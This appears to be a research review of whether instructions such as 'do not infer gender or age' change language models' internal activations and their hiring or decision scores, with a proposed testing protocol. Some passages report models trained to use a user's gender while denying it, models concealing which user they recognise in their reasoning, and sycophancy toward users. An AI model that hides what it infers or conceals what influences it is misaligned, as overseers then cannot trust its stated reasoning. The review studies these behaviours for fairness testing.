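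Two findings are more likely to carry over to instructions about gender and age. First, instructions can change activations, mostly in the later layers, even when the output stays the same, so "do not infer gender or age" could have an internal effect that is not visible in the answer. Second, there is little evidence that forbidding a concept makes it much more prominent. Claude showed smaller traces of a concept when told not to think about it than when told to think about it, and the traces in Gemma 3 27B were tiny.

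Gurnee and colleagues also ran an experiment on grammatical properties of text. They gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, preceded by one of two questions. When the question asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", which is an adjective, but words such as "adjective" did not appear in the lens. Those words did appear when the question asked for the part of speech. A similar test with the past tense gave the same result. Claude used the property in both cases, and the question only affected whether the property's name appeared in the lens. The experiment tested grammar rather than gender, and neither question forbade anything, but the employer's instruction might similarly remove the word "woman" from the lens while Maria's gender continued to affect her score.

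## What an instruction changes in the answer and in the activations

An instruction not to infer gender or age could change a model's answers about a person, what its activations contain, or both. Researchers have mostly measured the answers, because that requires no access to the activations.

### Guessing who wrote a question

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 ordinary questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to guess who had written each one. The prompt offered two options per attribute: male or female, Black or White, low or high income, urban or rural, and low or high education. The researchers had filtered out questions with names, pronouns or cultural references, so the sensible answer was that there was no way to tell.

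GPT-5 almost always gave that answer, although the prompt did not offer it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok-4 and GPT-4.1 mini guessed nearly every time. Most models that guessed a gender favoured "male", and guesses about race were almost always "White". Qwen2.5-72B rarely guessed gender or race, but it guessed the writer's education for more than 95% of the questions.

The researchers then instructed the models not to make assumptions from stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if a question contained no clear clues. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared. Most of the remaining guesses were that the writer was highly educated. Claude 3.5 Haiku still guessed more than the other models.

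A plain instruction can therefore have a large effect on stated guesses, but the new prompt both discouraged guessing and gave the models permission to decline, which the original prompt had not given. Permission alone might have worked equally well. The instruction also applied only where there were no clear clues, so a model that followed it exactly could still answer "female" for Maria, because her name is a clear clue.

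Panda and colleagues also looked for signs that the guesses affected the models' answers. Three models answered each question normally, then again for a male user and for a female user. On average, the normal answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For the 157 questions that GPT-4.1 mini attributed to men, the normal answer's average distance was 0.93 from the male version and 0.96 from the female one. This doesn't prove that the model inferred the writer's gender while answering, because a model that associates mutual funds with men may have a standard answer about them that already resembles the one it would write for a man. The results for the "Unknown" instruction count only stated guesses, so they don't show whether the instruction would have changed these answers too.

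Even stated guesses are easy to undercount. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that some responses that began with a gender-neutral pronoun revealed a gender later. This happened in about 1% of cases when the prompt had drawn attention to gender and 2% when it had not. An employer who checks Maria's assessment for gendered words would therefore need to read all of it.

### A denial is weak evidence

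Cywiński and colleagues made the model that used a gender but denied knowing it by training Gemma 2 9B on 500 examples of advice suited to users of one gender, examples of how to deflect questions about that gender, and a much larger amount of unrelated chat. No example stated the gender, so the model had to infer it from the advice. On questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender, the trained model did about as well as the original model did with the gender stated in its prompt.

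During one of the model's denials, tools that translate middle-layer activations into words showed strong signs of "female", although the researchers chose that example for its clarity. The model had learned in training that all users had the same gender, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model infers someone's gender from a name.

The most effective ways of revealing the secret worked without access to activations. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. An employer could try the same with Maria's application, starting the reply with "The applicant is a". If the model continues with "woman", it can infer her gender despite the instruction. However, the opening words may have prompted the inference, as a direct question might.

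Models can also omit information without being trained to hide it. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude behaves differently with people it recognises. They supplied the identities of 280 people, some famous and some not, through the email address and memory file that a coding assistant normally sees. The tasks were unrelated to the user. In one, Claude chose an action in a moral dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to follow through.

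Claude Sonnet 5 was 1.4 percentage points less confident on average with well-known AI researchers than with ordinary users, and 5 points less confident with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Across all the tasks, the two Claude models tested mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%), although only summaries of that reasoning were available.

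Of 24 models from several developers, 22 became less confident when Askell was the user. GLM-4.6 mentioned her in 64% of its reasoning traces and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 63%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. The shifts in behaviour were small, and the study did not test gender or age.

If a model doesn't mention gender when instructed not to infer it, an employer needs to know how often the model mentioned gender without the instruction before crediting the instruction. Suppose the model mentions gender in only 1% of its assessments without the instruction. Even if the instruction does nothing, an employer who reads 100 assessments has a 37% chance of finding no mention (0.99¹⁰⁰). Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, add that stopping a model from stating what it infers about its user may make the inference harder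 to inspect without removing its influence.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have run the same gender or age probe with and without an instruction not to infer the attribute. Several come close, but each lacks a different part of that comparison.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tested an instruction to ignore demographics, but measured its effect on film recommendations. GPT-4o wrote pairs of conversations that each ended with a request for five films. Only one conversation in each pair contained cues to the user's race, gender or age. The more a cue changed the activations in the layers that carried its effect, the more it tended to change the recommended films, with a correlation of up to 0.87.

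The researchers then combined two kinds of cue in one conversation and tried to suppress one of them, either with the instruction or by altering the activations along that cue's average direction. The table shows how far the plots of the recommended films moved away from the plots of films the model recommended in response to the targeted cue. Higher numbers mean more suppression, and negative numbers mean the plots moved closer.

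| Targeted cue (other cue present) | Mistral-7B, instruction | Mistral-7B, altered activations | Qwen3-8B, instruction | Qwen3-8B, altered activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (race) | 0.014 | 0.235 | 0.031 | 0.078 |
| Gender (age) | −0.013 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.078 |
| Age (race) | 0.007 | 0.169 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Age (gender) | 0.004 | −0.008 | 0.006 | 0.055 |

The instruction had little effect on either model, but the comparison favours the other method because it uses a strength of 5. At a strength of 1, the method removes the cue's component exactly. At 5, it reverses the component and makes it four times as large, and this reversal, rather than the removal of the cue, could be what pushes the films away from the cue. The results also don't show why the instruction did so little. It may have left the cue's signal unchanged, or weakened it without changing many of the films. Yan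 and colleagues could have checked by measuring the difference in activations again with the instruction in the prompt.

Other text in a prompt can change what the activations indicate about age. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* switched users in the middle of a conversation. When the prompt announced the switch, the age group indicated by the activations changed immediately. Without an announcement, the change usually took one or two turns. However, announcing a new user signals that the earlier estimate may no longer apply. An instruction such as "do not infer age" doesn't signal this, because Maria is still the applicant.

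Even without an instruction to ignore group, a model can make nearly equal decisions while its activations differ by group. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. The model approved 27.1% of applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names, and its decision differed in only 22 pairs. But the average difference between the two groups' activations at the last token grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the final layer.

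The difference began to grow at layer 24 and peaked at layer 46, but the activations as a whole also grow from layer to layer, and the difference was about 1% of their size at both points. It was much larger than the difference between two sets of names from the same racial group, so using different names does not fully explain it.

Tripathy and Buckmann then had another model search for prompts that would create a racial gap. One successful prompt, which never mentioned race, told Gemma to consider how well the applicant's name and location fitted the area's successful homeowners. Gemma then approved 24.4% of applications with White names and 2.8% of those with Black names. Similarly, if an instruction only stops Maria's gender from affecting her score, another sentence in the employer's prompt, such as a request to look for "cultural fit", might restore the effect.

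Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, trained probes under two prompts, one of which added only the sentence "Let's think step by step". The probes predicted how the model would answer questions about gender stereotypes, not anyone's gender. The options were a stereotyped answer, its opposite and "cannot be determined", which was always correct. With the extra sentence, the probes generally matched the model's answers less often in Qwen2.5-7B and in QwQ, a model trained for reasoning, but more often in Qwen2.5-32B.

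Pearman and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting leaves gender bias in the activations. Their probes are weak evidence for this, because a model about to choose an answer must carry information about that answer, whether or not the model is biased. The probes also ran on different text for each prompt, since one prompt made the model write out its reasoning first. Still, the mixed results suggest that an employer shouldn't assume an instruction that changes one model's activations will have the same effect on another's.

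### Training that made a model read "black" as a colour

Training can change what a model represents even when the prompt stays the same. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Llama 3 before and after alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and teaches it to avoid harmful answers. They used the words "black" and "white", which can refer to races or colours. In the explicit questions, they asked whether the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the implicit questions, they asked it to pair the words itself.

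In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment reduced the share of answers that linked "black" with weapons, guilt or negative words from 49.6% to 8.1% on explicit questions. On implicit questions, it raised that share from 64.1% to 91.4%.

Sun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit questions into a new prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model made "color" the more likely answer, while those from the unaligned model made "race" very slightly more likely. The researchers suggest that the aligned model's safeguards respond to race, so they do not act when the model reads the words as colours. Consistent with this, the share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2% when they replaced the activations for the two words with ones from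 the phrase "Race: black and white".

The increase on implicit questions may overstate the bias against people. A model that takes "black" as a colour might pair it with "revolver" because many revolvers are black. When the prompt made clear that the words were colours, the share was almost the same, at 93.6%. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, it was 38.5%, below the 50% expected from random pairing. The activations for these names clearly favoured "race", so alignment had not stopped the model from representing race when the text implied it.

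Still, the replacement experiment shows that representing a group more strongly can make answers less stereotyped. Gender could work the same way in hiring. Suppose Maria's application shows a five-year gap. A model might disregard the gap if it connects it with raising children, but otherwise count it as five missing years. An instruction that weakened this connection could lower her score, even though it would seem to have worked when tested with a probe.

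### When a probe detects the instruction

A probe can also appear to find bias when it has only detected an instruction. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to recognise when a prompt was likely to cause a biased answer. The biased prompts contained a trigger for bias, such as an irrelevant number before an estimate. The control prompts began with an instruction to think carefully and rely on objective facts. The probes distinguished the two with over 99% accuracy, even in early layers, but further analysis showed they were detecting the instruction.

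Huang and colleagues then put an instruction of the same form in both sets. For stereotypes, one version described demographic information as a useful cue to people's behaviour, and the other called it unreliable. Accuracy was still 93.9%. This design is better, but the two versions still differ in wording, so a program that searched for "do not reliably" could separate them perfectly. In Llama, the stereotype probe worked best at the second of 80 layers, where the model has done little processing. The new probes may therefore also detect the instruction to some extent.

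A tester can avoid this problem by training the probe to predict the applicant's gender and using the same instruction for women and men. If only some applications contain the instruction, the proportion must be the same for both groups. If 80% of the women's applications and 20% of the men's contained it, a probe that detected only the instruction would identify gender with 80% accuracy.

### How to run the direct test

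A direct test would give a model the same applications under several prompts and measure both its activations and its scores. Anyone with an open-weight model and a few thousand applications could run it.

1. Prepare pairs of applications that are identical except for a woman's or a man's name. Keep both versions of an application on the same side of the split between training and test data, and use different names on each side. The test needs hundreds of names, because 2,000 applications that share 40 names reveal little about how the model treats other names. For age, the pairs could differ only in a stated birth year, such as 1967 or 1993, with a degree from 2015 and the same work history.

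2. Write three sentences with the same number of tokens. One is the instruction, "do not infer gender or age". Another mentions gender and age without forbidding anything, such as "applicants may be of any gender or age". The last forbids something unrelated, such as rewarding a neat layout. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* used a similar design, varying separately whether a prompt drew attention to gender and whether it contained an instruction.

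3. Place each sentence before the application in one prompt and after it in another. With a version that has no added sentence, this makes seven prompts.

4. Run every application under every prompt. Save the score, the written assessment, and the activations at the name and at the last token before the score.

5. Train a probe on the runs without an added sentence, then apply it unchanged to the others. Report AUC as well as accuracy, because AUC doesn't fall when a sentence shifts every applicant's activations by the same amount.

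6. Train a new probe for each of the other prompts, using the same number of examples.

7. Train a text-only classifier on the same split to find the floor, which depends only on spelling because nothing but the name differs within each pair. If the floor is 0.75 and a probe's score falls from 0.95 to 0.75 with the instruction, the remaining signal may be no more than spelling.

8. As a causal check, shift the activations for the women's applications by the average difference between men and women, and measure how much the scores change under each prompt. Use the same shift for every prompt.

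The causal check needs a control, because any disturbance to the activations can change a score. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated their intervention with the difference between two sets of names from the same racial group, and it changed far fewer decisions. A tester could do the same with two sets of women's names. The shift should also be close in size to the average difference between groups, whereas Tripathy and Buckmann's was up to 40 times as large. If shifting the activations has no effect, the tester may have used the wrong direction. When Holmov and colleagues tried to change what Llama-3.1-8B answered about its user, a direction computed in the usual way changed 21% of answers, while one trained for the purpose changed 78%.

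They also found that probes trained on explicit statements about users transferred poorly to real conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on similar statements but 0.43 on real conversations, where they had to predict the model's own guesses about the user. A tester who wants to know how the model handles hobbies and phrasing should therefore train and test probes on applications that include these cues, as well as on the pairs that differ only in name.

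The wording of the instruction may also matter. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) told models to "IGNORE all gender and race information" in one prompt, and in another asked what they would have decided if they had not known either. For both prompts, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "ignoring gender and race, my answer would be". A tester who copies this method should start the reply in a similar way for the control sentences. Otherwise, the word "gender" will appear just before the score in only some of the prompts.

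The table uses invented numbers to show how to read the results. Suppose that without any added sentence, the probe has an AUC of 0.95, men score 0.40 points higher than women, and the causal check raises the women's scores by 0.40 points. The rows show possible results with the instruction.

| AUC of the original probe | AUC of a new probe | Score change in the causal check | Gap between men and women | Likely meaning |
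|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 | No effect on gender |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Blocking before the output |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Re-encoding in a form the model still uses |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Weakening to a quarter of the original strength |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | Removal, at least where the probes looked |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Information that both probes missed |

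The causal check separates removal, after which the later layers would still respond to gender, from blocking, after which they barely do.

The control sentences show what caused a change. If forbidding a neat layout has the same effect as forbidding the model to infer gender or age, the cause is probably the extra text or the presence of any prohibition. If merely mentioning gender and age has the same effect, forbidding the inference has no additional effect.

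Testing the instruction both before and after the application helps show where the change happens. If the instruction works only when it comes before the application, it probably changes how the model processes the name or the text that follows. If it works equally well after the application, the change can happen at later tokens. The tester can also check the software by putting the instruction last, which should leave the activations at the name unchanged.

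An employer who uses a closed commercial model can still compare the scores for Maria and Mario under all seven prompts.

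## Whether instructions change scores and decisions

Researchers have compared the scores that commercial and open models give with and without instructions to ignore gender and race, not to discriminate, or to be fair. Many of these instructions reduced the differences between groups, but some increased them. In one study, the instructions also moved the answers further from those the same models gave when the text did not reveal anyone's gender or race.

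### Anthropic's tests of Claude 2

In 2023 Anthropic gave its Claude 2 model short descriptions of people awaiting a decision, such as a student applying for a scholarship or a patient hoping for a kidney transplant. Claude had to answer "yes" or "no", with "yes" meant to be the better outcome for the person. Anthropic combined 70 scenarios with three genders, five races and nine ages from 20 to 100 to make 9,450 prompts. Without further instructions, Claude favoured some groups and disadvantaged others in certain settings. Some instructions greatly reduced both effects. According to the technology news site TechRepublic, these told Claude to reduce discrimination, to ignore affirmative action, or to treat the demographic details as a mistake or as something it could not legally consider.

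Christian and Mazor later reported faults in these prompts in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. A language model had written separate text for each combination of gender, race and age, and in 91% of the sets that should have differed only by race, other wording differed too. A scenario about joining the army described a 60-year-old white woman as "elderly" and a 60-year-old Hispanic woman as "young". In two scenarios, "yes" was the worse outcome for the person. In one of these, it meant permanently suspending their account.

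Some of the original gaps may therefore come from the surrounding text and not from Claude's treatment of gender or race. The faults matter less for the effect of the instructions, because the same texts appeared with and without the instructions. But a smaller gap doesn't show that Claude gave the answers it would have given without seeing the demographic details.

### Answers that move away from the blind baseline

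To test that, Christian and Mazor turned 65 of the scenarios into templates in which only the words for gender and race changed, along with pronouns and grammar. Two genders and four races gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts mentioned neither attribute and used "they", and the answers to these were the blind baseline. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers measured each answer as

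response = logit of "yes" − logit of "no"

A response of 0 means the two words are equally likely. Counting only these two words, a response of 1 means a 73% chance of "yes", and a response of 3 means a 95% chance.

Both models systematically favoured some groups when given no instruction about gender or race. The researchers then added one of three instructions and measured how far, on average, the responses were from the blind baseline in either direction.

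| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B, mean distance in logits | GPT-4.1, mean distance in logits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate based on race or gender" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Please IGNORE all gender and race information" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know the person's gender or race | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction increased the distance, and the one that directly asked for the blind answer increased it most. But the instructions mostly shrank the average differences between groups, though they did not eliminate them. Both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women became slightly stronger under the last two.

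An instruction could reverse the direction of the bias in individual scenarios. GPT-4.1 originally favoured men for a scholarship by 0.67 logits, but when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender or race, it favoured women by 1.95. Qwen originally favoured women for the same scholarship by 0.22, but favoured men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

The instructions also affected how often the models approved people overall. Both models leaned further towards "yes" under the "ignore" instruction than they did when blind. Asking them what they would have decided had a similar effect, particularly in scenarios where the blind answer was "no".

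### How a gap can shrink while the distance grows

Suppose a model's blind response is 0, its response to a woman is 2, and its response to a man is 1. An instruction then changes its response to the woman to 3.1 and its response to the man to 3.0.

| | Woman | Man | Blind baseline | Gap | Mean distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
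| With the instruction | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.05 |

The blind model would approve the woman and the man half the time each. With the instruction, the model approves the woman 96% of the time and the man 95%. The gap between them has shrunk by nine tenths, but their mean distance from the blind model's approval rate has doubled.

The two measures can move in opposite directions because they depend on different parts of the response. Let c be the shift that both people share, and let d be the part that depends on gender:

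woman = blind + c + d

man = blind + c − d

The gap is 2d. If c is positive and larger than d, the mean distance is c. In the example, c rises from 1.5 to 3.05 while d falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

If an instruction shifts every applicant's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but an employer who invites everyone above a fixed score may invite more or fewer people. If the shift varies between applications, it can also change the ranking for reasons unrelated to qualifications.

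Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average gap. If a model favours women by two logits in half the scenarios and men by two logits in the other half, the average gap is zero. Yet if the blind baseline is midway between the responses for women and men in each scenario, every response is still one logit away from it. Christian and Mazor therefore argue for measuring bias case by case.

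The blind prompts apparently contained no instruction about discrimination, so part of the added distance may be a general reaction to the extra sentence. Adding the same sentence to the blind prompts would show how much. The researchers also supplied the opening words of Qwen's replies, but this can't fully explain the added distance, because GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern without them.

A distance in logits also doesn't measure how many decisions changed. Moving from 0 to 4 raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 98%, but moving from 5 to 9 only raises it from 99.3% to 99.99%. GPT-4.1's probabilities also varied so much between identical requests that the researchers averaged 50 calls for each measurement. An employer who compares Maria and Mario once each could mistake this variation for bias.

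### Asking a copy that has not seen the details

Christian and Mazor next gave the models both the original scenario and a redacted version, which they inserted into the conversation as if the model had written it. They told the model to imagine that it had never seen the original. Gender and race no longer had a detectable average effect on the responses. But the mean distance from the blind baseline was 3.81 logits for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, well above the distance without any instruction. GPT-4.1 now leaned too far towards "yes" and Qwen too far towards "no". The original text was still in the prompt, so it could influence later tokens. The unusual conversation may also have shifted the responses by itself.

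The researchers then gave each model a tool that sent a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, which could see only that prompt, and returned the copy's answer. GPT-4.1 never explicitly included the person's race or gender in these prompts, but under the "ignore" instruction, a third of its prompts contained gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's. Some prompts also left out the question, as though the copy could read the earlier conversation.

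Because of these errors, the main test used correctly redacted requests that the researchers had prepared. They showed each model a "yes" or a "no" from its blind copy and measured whether it followed that answer. The overall chance of "yes" is then

P(yes) = P(copy says yes) × P(yes after the copy's yes) + P(copy says no) × P(yes after the copy's no)

Suppose the copy outputs "yes" 70% of the time. If the first model outputs "yes" 95% of the time after receiving "yes" and 10% of the time after receiving "no", its overall chance of outputting "yes" is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 69.5%.

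Both models mostly followed their copies' answers. Under all three instructions, the models' responses were closer to the blind baseline than without instructions, and no longer significantly favoured any group. The tool also leaves a record, so an employer can read what the model sent to its copy and see whether it overruled the copy's answer.

The same study also tested information about which side of a dispute the user is on, which a model should likewise disregard. On average, GPT-4.1 supported a position by 9.34 logits more when it was the user's. When told not to be biased in the user's favour, it overcorrected and preferred the other side by 5.94. Qwen's preference for the user started at 16.10 and stayed above 11 under every instruction. Both models favoured the user much less when given answers from blind copies, but GPT-4.1 still followed its copy more often when the copy agreed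 with the user (83% of cases) than when it didn't (76%).

An employer could skip the tool and send the model only a redacted application, but the result would then depend on how well it was redacted. In the 65 scenarios, gender appeared only in explicit words and pronouns, which a template can replace. Real applications contain other clues to gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender could still be inferred from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording.

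### A fairness sentence in requests for salary estimates

Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. They wrote requests for pay and pricing advice from technology workers in India. Each request stated one fact about the person, such as a caste, religion, gender, disability or home region, and the rest of the text stayed the same. The researchers measured the difference between the amounts suggested for two such people as a percentage of their average:

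gap = |amount A − amount B| / average of A and B × 100

If a model suggests 10 for one graduate and 8 for another, the gap is the difference, 2, divided by the mean, 9, or 22%. The average gap across all the tasks and nine models was 20.2%.

For salary estimates, the researchers repeated the test with an extra sentence in the system prompt: "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased." In English, the average gap fell for seven of the nine models. It fell most for Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, from 46.8% to 34.9%. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 also improved clearly, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which started with small gaps, improved only slightly. The gap rose very slightly for DeepSeek V3.2 and more clearly for GLM 5.1. In Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, the gap grew only for GLM 5.1.

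These gaps measure inconsistency as well as favouritism, because the formula ignores which person receives more. Suppose a model suggests 10 for a man and 8 for a woman in one request, and the reverse in the next. The average gap is 22%, although neither gender gains overall. Nair and colleagues measured consistency separately, on a scale where 1 means every request ranks the groups in the same order. In English, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.27, Sarvam 0.12 and DeepSeek 0.11. Sarvam's ranking of the groups also changed when the researchers reworded the question. Sarvam may therefore have improved largely by answering less erratically.

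The published effect of the sentence combines all the groups, so it doesn't show what happened to the gender gap. The researchers also didn't compare the estimates with a blind baseline, which is what the model would have suggested for an unidentified graduate. The sentence could have brought two estimates closer together while moving both away from that baseline.

An instruction that helps with one model may do nothing, or cause harm, with its replacement. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that racial bias in résumé screening reversed direction between model generations and also depended on the prompt. Other sentences in the prompt can matter too. In their hiring tests, Tan and colleagues found some evidence that asking models to explain their decisions increased the differences between groups.

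### Invented people

In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) asked models to invent people rather than judge them. Their standard prompt requested 20 diverse user profiles, each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and interest. They measured how strongly each of the four identity attributes predicted each of the other four, for 16 combinations in total. For example, gender would strongly predict occupation if every nurse were a woman and every engineer a man.

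The debiasing version told the models to represent a range of groups and to "avoid stereotypes and keep descriptions neutral and inclusive". It produced no statistically significant improvement in any of the 16 combinations.

The comparison apparently covered only six models, three from the GPT-5 family and three from Mistral, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. But the results show no sign of one. The study describes its significance tests as tests for a reduction in bias. If they were one-sided, a p-value above 0.5 means that the measured bias rose on average, and 14 of the 16 p-values are above 0.5. The standard prompt already asked for diverse profiles, so the second request may have had little to add.

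The instruction did change the profiles. When the models were ranked by how strongly they linked gender and occupation, the ranking with the instruction was almost unrelated to the ranking without it. An employer who saw different output after adding such an instruction could wrongly assume that the output had become fairer.

### Photographs of nurses and doctors

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GGSS*, tested an instruction on four open models that accept images and text. They used sets of photographs showing the same person with a different apparent race or gender. In one test, the models answered multiple-choice questions about the person's salary or education, and the researchers measured how much the answers varied by race. In another, the models identified the occupation of people pictured as nurses or doctors, and the researchers compared how often the models correctly recognised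 male and female nurses.

The instruction followed every question. It included the words "do NOT let the person's perceived race, ethnicity, or gender influence your answer" and told the model to rely only on relevant visual evidence.

| Model | Variation in salary answers by race, before and after | Gender gap in recognising nurses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 25.75 → 18.88 | 42.5 → 42.5 points |
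| Qwen3-VL-4B | 14.65 → 14.29 | 40.0 → 45.0 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 8.70 → 16.06 | 60.0 → 35.0 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.87 → 9.04 | 62.5 → 57.5 points |

The same sentence almost doubled the effect of race in LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B but substantially reduced its gender gap, so an employer who checked only the gender gap would have thought the instruction worked. In a third test, the models had to choose which of two versions of a person earned more. The effect of race fell by 19% in Qwen3-VL-4B and rose by 16% in Pixtral-12B. The two LLaVA models had shown no effect to begin with.

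Some of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. The gender gaps are all multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 photographs for each gender. If so, the increase in Qwen3-VL-4B could come from two photographs, while the 25-point fall in LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B corresponds to about ten.

### "Do not infer", "ignore" and "do not discriminate"

"Do not infer gender" only forbids drawing a conclusion, so it does not apply if the application already states that Maria is a woman. "Ignore gender" applies whether the application states her gender or only hints at it. "Do not discriminate" concerns the result, and a model could follow it while using Maria's gender, for example to raise a score that would otherwise probably be too low.

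A model could also obey "do not infer" and still disadvantage women, for example by lowering the score of everyone with a career break.

The newer tests differ both in what they told the models to do and in how the models learned about the person.

| Test | What the instruction demanded | Source of the person's gender or group |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no decisions | Not discriminating, ignoring the information, or answering as if unaware of it | Stated in the text |
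| Salary estimates | A fair and unbiased response | Stated in the text |
| Invented profiles | Diversity, neutral descriptions and no stereotypes | Invented by the model |
| Photographs | Not letting race, ethnicity or gender influence the answer | Visible in the picture |

Only the models that saw photographs had to infer someone's gender or race, and they were told not to let it influence them, rather than not to infer it. So none of these tests shows what "do not infer gender" does to Maria's score. Her name hints at her gender without stating it, so "ignore" and "do not infer" could both apply.

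Models respond differently depending on the wording. When Qwen and GPT-4.1 could choose whether to consult a blind copy, Qwen did so in 30% of cases under "ignore" and 1% under "do not discriminate", while GPT-4.1 did so in 24% and 0%. The models evidently treated "ignore", at least some of the time, as an instruction to find out what they would say without the information, but almost never treated "do not discriminate" that way.

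None of the four newer tests covers age. Christian and Mazor left it out because changing the age made many of the scenarios absurd. In Anthropic's original prompts, one 20-year-old was a retired schoolteacher, and some versions of the army scenario described a 100-year-old recruit with "great potential". In other scenarios, an age limit or a difference in experience could justify a different answer. Cao and colleagues asked for a range of ages in their debiasing instruction, but the profiles had no field for age, so they couldn't measure the result. An employer who adds "do not infer gender or age" to a prompt therefore can't use these results to judge whether the part about age works.

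### Why scores don't reveal what happened inside

As in the earlier toy calculation, an instruction that halves a model's gender gap may have halved the gender signal in the model's activations, halved the weight that later layers give this signal, or reduced both by smaller amounts.

The photographs offer a partial way to tell these apart. A model of this kind first converts a picture into activations in a separate component, then passes them to the language model that processes the question. Sun and colleagues point out that the text prompt can't affect the activations at the end of this first stage, because the model computes them before they interact with the text. The fairness instruction was part of the text, so it can't have changed these activations or any information they contained about the person's gender. Yet with the instruction, the gender gap of LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B fell from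 60 to 35 points.

The change must have happened later, inside the language model, where the same ambiguity remains.

An unchanged score is just as ambiguous. Pixtral's gender gap was 42.5 points with and without the instruction, but a one-word answer shows only which word was most probable. If the probability of "nurse" fell from 90% to 60%, the model would still answer "nurse". Similarly, Claude's activations changed in the aquarium tests while the sentences it copied stayed the same.

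## Steering and erasing the representation

Scores alone can't show whether an instruction removed gender from a model's activations or only changed how later layers used it. With an open-weight model, researchers can test this by altering the activations and checking whether the score changes. If moving Maria's activations away from "woman" still changes her score when the instruction is in the prompt, the activations still contained a gender signal that the model could use.

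### The arithmetic of an edit

The usual gender direction is the difference between two averages:

d = average activation for women − average activation for men

Additive steering adds a multiple of this difference to an activation h:

steered activation = h + α × d

An α of 1 moves the activation by the average difference between women and men, and an α of −1 moves it the same distance in the opposite direction.

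An edit moves the activation to a chosen position instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. Dividing d by its length gives u, a direction of length 1. Multiplying the matching numbers in h and u and adding the results gives h·u, the position of the activation along the direction. Then

edited activation = h − (h·u − b) × u

where b is the target position. For a neutral edit, b is halfway between the average positions of women and men. Because b need not be zero, this is an affine edit. Setting b to zero deletes the component along the direction entirely.

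Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which average (13, 9) for women and (7, 1) for men. The difference d is (6, 8), and dividing it by its length, 10, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The average position along u is 15 for women and 5 for men, so the neutral midpoint is 10.

| | Maria | Mario |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (17, 6) | (11, −2) |
| Position along the direction | 15 | 5 |
| Edited to the midpoint | (14, 2) | (14, 2) |
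| Edited to zero | (8, −6) | (8, −6) |

Steering Maria's activation with α = −1 turns it into Mario's. Both edits make the two activations identical, but the midpoint edit moves each by only 5. The other edit moves Maria's by 15 and Mario's by 5, to a position that is normal for neither women nor men and that later layers may process badly.

Maria's and Mario's activations end up identical only because they differed exactly along d. If Mario's activation had been (12, −2), the midpoint edit would have changed it to (14.64, 1.52). That would still differ slightly from Maria's edited activation, (14, 2), and later layers could use the difference.

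### Anti-bias instructions that failed in longer prompts

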